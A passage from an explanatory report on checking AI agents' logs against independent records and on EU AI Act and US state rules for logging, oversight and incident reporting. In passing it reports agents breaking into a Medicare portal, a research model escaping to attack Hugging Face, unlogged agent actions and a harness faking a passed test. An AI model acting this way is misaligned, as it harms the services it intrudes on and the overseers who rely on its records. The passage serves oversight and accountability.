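| Yes | Yes | The records agree |
| No | Yes | The transcript omits it, or another program sent the data |
| Yes | No | The entry is false, the transfer failed, or the network log has a gap |
| No | No | Nothing happened, or both records missed it |

A mismatch between records shows investigators where to look but often has several possible explanations. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway record of which program sent each email would have shown which explanation was correct. Zhao recommends that companies name an independent record for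 every kind of consequential action and routinely compare it with the agent's log.

Dai and colleagues measured how well this works by comparing the harness's transcript with a record made by a separate process. That process recorded the messages between harness and model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Anything missing from the transcript counted as an omission, and anything found only in the transcript counted as an invention or alteration.

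The comparison used rules fixed in advance and found 64 of 66 planted alterations. The search for invented content raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of those 84, in which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts when it used only the exceptions named beforehand. The false alarms almost disappeared after Dai and colleagues saw these records and added more exceptions. A company starting to compare records this way can expect many false alarms at first.

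Reading the transcript alone worked much worse. In one test, groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered transcripts. One AI model flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones.

The second record must come from a point the harness cannot influence. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the transcript. The record of messages then contained the same false result, but the record of running programs included the test's exit code, which indicated failure. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The runs lasted at most seven minutes, so they show little about how well the method would work for agents that run for days.

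The service that an agent contacts could also provide the second record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The owner could then find requests missing from the agent's own log. But the service has to join the scheme, and it identifies the owner from the agent's authorisation token, so an agent that got in without logging in, as one did at the Medicare portal, would probably leave no receipt.

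### Confidential content, deletion and storage

Website certificates are public, but an agent's log may contain medical records or passwords. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore put only hashes and basic details, such as the time and the tool, in the protected log. They encrypt each event's content with its own key and store it separately. A company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. However, the system calculates these keys from a single key for the whole batch, so anyone who gets that key can read every event in the batch.

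A company can also delete content without breaking the tree. If it erases e5 but keeps h5, the proofs for the other seven entries still work. If the content is encrypted, the company can destroy the event's key instead, but it must also destroy or replace the batch key, which could otherwise be used to recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

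The remaining hash may also reveal what a deleted entry contained. Someone who suspects that the entry included a particular phone number could rebuild it, hash it and compare the two hashes. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the content. Investigators can then still confirm that the entry existed, but can no longer check what it contained.

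The hashes take up little space. A tree with a million entries contains about two million of them, or 64 MB. The second record takes up much more. In Dai and colleagues' main test, it needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the transcripts. It actually used 2.78 times as much, because they stored every version of files that some harnesses kept rewriting. Even at the lower ratio, the 50 petabytes in OpenAI's review would require another 54 petabytes.

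Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to check a particular claim. For an approved email, these could be the sender, recipient, time, approval and a hash of the attachment. This saves space and exposes less personal data, although the law may require the company to keep even those fields for a minimum period.

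## The European Union's rules on logs and human oversight

Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency, but nobody refuses to deal with an AI agent because its operator keeps poor logs or none. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages, requires logs and human oversight for some AI systems. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Others fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

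### Which systems the duties cover

The duties apply to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or a medical device that EU law requires an outside body to check. It can also be high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists its use. The annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Some listed systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for instance if they only perform a narrow procedural task.

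An agent that writes code or maintains a customer database is normally not high-risk. These rules would therefore not require logging or human oversight for most of the agents in the earlier cases, however much damage they could do.

The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and a year later for products. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force six days before the first of the original dates. The articles on monitoring and incident reports still apply from August 2026, but they probably have no practical effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until the later dates.

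Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical units for years without adding a log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the Act's preamble, a significant change is one that the provider had not planned in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. That test is hard to apply to a model that its owner retrains every month, especially if the system is too old to have had such an assessment.

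### Is a system that controls an electricity network high-risk?

Suppose a regional electricity company buys an AI system that opens and closes switches on its network to keep power lines from overheating. When the system finds no other route for the current, it disconnects some customers. The vendor is the provider and the electricity company is the deployer.

Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Under the Omnibus definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. This system qualifies because an overheated line can start a fire. A system that only forecasts demand to help the company buy power cheaply would not qualify.

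A system that adjusts voltages to reduce losses is a harder case. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, but it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a badly wrong voltage might do that. The Act's original preamble also describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but are not necessary for it to function. A vendor could therefore argue that a controller in constant use is necessary for the network to function, and so is not a safety component. That argument is weak when the stated purpose is to prevent fires, but the vendor writes the statement of purpose and has a reason to call its product an efficiency tool. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the final version may settle some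 of these cases.

### What the system must record

One night in February 2028, the system acts on a reading from a faulty sensor and cuts off a district for two hours. The vendor first sold this model in January, so the full duties apply.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the records must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act gives no specific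 guidance on which data to record, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes.

The electricity company's log could therefore contain little more than a time and "switch 14 opened". An investigator would also want the sensor reading, the software version, the alternatives the system rejected and the name of anyone who approved the action. A regulator could reasonably argue that the short entry breaches Article 12, because nobody could use it to identify the faulty sensor as a risk. But the regulator might first see the log after a blackout, when the missing details no longer exist. Article 12 also does not require the hash trees or outside copies that would reveal later tampering.

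Article 13 requires the vendor to give the electricity company instructions for use that describe the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. These requirements do not entitle the company to the model's weights or to a transcript of its reasoning.

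### What the overseer must be able to do

The system's design must allow people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the vendor must enable the overseer to do, here an engineer in the control room:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
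- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it has done;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

On the February night, the engineer would need to see which line the system classifies as too hot, which sensor it relies on and whether neighbouring sensors give similar readings. If her screen shows only the switch positions, she can't tell a necessary disconnection from a mistaken one. If the stop function freezes the switches halfway through a sequence, it may leave another line overloaded, so the vendor has to work out in advance what a safe state is.

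Article 14 does not require the engineer to approve each action. It requires only measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. A system that must react within a second would be useless if it waited for her, so she could lawfully learn of some disconnections after they happen. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

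Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof. It recommends evidence of who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and whom to call next. In the example, an engineer who needs her manager's permission to reconnect a district at three in the morning would lack the authority that the Act requires.

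### Who holds the records

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs they control. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

| Record of the February night | Who holds it | Minimum period under the AI Act |
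|---|---|---|
| Event log on the electricity company's servers | Electricity company | Six months |
| Copy of the log that the system sends to the vendor | Vendor | Six months |
| Technical documentation, including test results | Vendor | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Requests to another developer's general-purpose model, if the system uses one | That developer | None specified |

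The last row could matter a great deal if the system uses a rented language model to choose which switch to open. The vendor and the model's developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. A careful vendor would include the model's logs in that agreement. If the agreement leaves them out, the best explanation of the blackout may be on the servers of a company with no duty to keep it.

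The regulator in this case is the national market surveillance authority, which can obtain far more information than the engineer sees on her screen. It can demand the technical documentation, the training data and any logs under the vendor's control, and the electricity company must cooperate with it. It can also request the source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

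Six months may be too short even if both companies follow the rules, as it would have been for the January break-in by Anthropic's model. Suppose an update in March introduces a bad setting that only affects the network during winter storms. If the first storm comes in December, the March logs may have been deleted three months earlier. The company could well be in breach, since a retention period that always ends before winter hardly suits the purpose of a system meant to handle winter loads, but the logs would still be missing.

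Storage costs do not justify such a short minimum here. With 5,000 measuring points, one reading per second and 20 bytes per reading, the network produces about 8.6 GB a day, or 1.6 TB in six months. Ten years of readings would take about 32 TB, which fits on a few hard disks. The calculation would be very different for a system that stores video or long transcripts.

### Reporting the blackout

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it is sold. The vendor might learn from this data that the same type of sensor has misled the system in three other cities. The Omnibus dropped a planned mandatory template for the monitoring plan. It instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

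If the blackout counts as a *serious incident*, the vendor must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* requires the report as soon as the vendor establishes that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is 15 days after the vendor or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The law firm Freshfields lists shorter deadlines of ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

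The two-hour blackout may not meet the definition. It disrupted critical infrastructure, but the power came back, so a lawyer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. If nobody was badly hurt and the outage caused no serious damage to property or the environment, it may not be reportable. It would be reportable if a patient's breathing machine had failed. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024), an early analysis of these rules, raises the question of how companies and authorities could assess the threshold uniformly.

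Electricity companies also have to report significant incidents under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, starting with an early warning within 24 hours. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the Commission proposed that companies in such sectors should report only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act, and report other incidents under the sector's own rules. But the exemption, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, covers only *providers* with equivalent duties. In the example, NIS2 binds the electricity company but may not bind the vendor. A bad switching decision, with no intruder and no failed computer, also probably isn't always an incident under a cybersecurity law. If the final guidance follows the draft, some errors by AI systems could go unreported under either law.

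All the deadlines depend on someone noticing the incident. If the electricity company first blames the weather and discovers the faulty sensor only in April, it may plausibly say that it became aware of the incident then. In the Australian case, a similar rule would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found the breach.

No article explicitly requires a person to read the logs. The vendor must analyse relevant data, and the electricity company must monitor the system according to the instructions. If the instructions require a weekly review of every disconnection, the company has to do it. If they mention only an automatic alarm, the company can probably leave the log unread until the alarm sounds. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and the Commission could use them to explain how often deployers should read the logs.

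### Late standards

Technical standards could supply much of the missing detail. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. An international project, ISO/IEC 24970, deals specifically with logging for AI systems.

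Work on the standards is behind schedule, and the European Union gave this delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Until it adopts a logging standard, each vendor has to choose which fields to log and defend the choice. A useful standard would at least require the system to log its inputs, its software version and any human approval, with clocks accurate enough to match the log to other records. Vendors now designing equipment for sale in 2028 need to know the requirements soon.

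### General-purpose models and tests inside the laboratory

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the models. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for the first report. These rules include no general duty to keep a log of each agent's run.

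The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, though not those for critical infrastructure. For these systems, its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to retain data. Anthropic could not dismiss these officials the way it can end its arrangement with METR. They can enter premises only within the EU, however, and most of the leading developers' offices are in the United States. The AI Office can also enforce only existing duties, and Article 12's logging requirements apply to a coding agent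 only if it is high-risk.

The Act mostly does not cover training and internal testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text, contains an exclusion for research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exclusion probably covers the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because that model was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the duty to report serious incidents could apply if OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market.

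The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies. The escape fits this definition badly, even though it led to an attack on a real company, because OpenAI had planned to keep the exercise sealed. A research agent that a developer deliberately sends onto the live web comes closer. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, apply in either case.

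The AI Act's preamble says that the duties on model developers should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer could therefore run a very capable agent internally for months before most of the EU's rules applied. Once the model is released, the rules cover part of that earlier period, because developers of models with systemic risk must also assess risks that arise from development.

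### State laws and the White House accord

American state laws focus on the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of such an incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This definition covers hidden behaviour more directly than the EU's, which depends on harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours.

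Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The AI Act does not require such an audit for the system in the electricity example. For most uses on the Annex III list, including infrastructure, the vendor checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. But an Illinois auditor would examine a developer's safety practices, and might never see a system that another company had built on the developer's model.

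The White House accord of September 2026 also includes an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Six companies signed it, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that dislikes its auditor's conclusions could leave, though it would have to do so publicly.

### Arguments about cost, privacy and attention

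Supporters of the EU's approach can cite almost every incident in 2026 in its support. Companies rarely know in advance which records they will need, so a duty to log before anything goes wrong is much more useful than a promise to investigate afterwards. The Act also gives the regulator a right to records that outside evaluators have so far had to negotiate for. It connects the vendor, which understands the system, with the deployer, which sees what happens in use. Without that link, each city might treat the misleading sensor as a local fault.

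Critics object to the cost, and the EU has partly conceded the point. The Omnibus describes the compliance burden as heavier than expected and lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. Storage is probably a minor part of the expense, because staff also have to decide what to log, document the decision and be able to find the right entries later. IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

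Privacy is a better argument for keeping some logs short. Detailed electricity readings can reveal when a household is asleep or away, and a record of each engineer's decisions also lets her employer monitor her. *Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR, notes that data protection law may override the six-month minimum. The electricity company can avoid much of the conflict by logging the load on each line and leaving out individual homes. There is no such easy solution for a system that ranks job applicants, because an investigator would need to see the personal data.

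The most fundamental criticism is of Article 14. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate systems and then are less likely to notice failures, so better systems would be harder to supervise. The essay goes too far in claiming that Article 14 fails to acknowledge this problem, since the Act mentions automation bias. But the Act only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not help an engineer who has watched 2,000 correct switching decisions in a row.

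The electricity company could test its oversight by running drills in which a simulator sometimes shows the engineer a faulty sensor, and counting how often she catches it. Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum success rate, so the company would also have to decide how many missed faults are too many.
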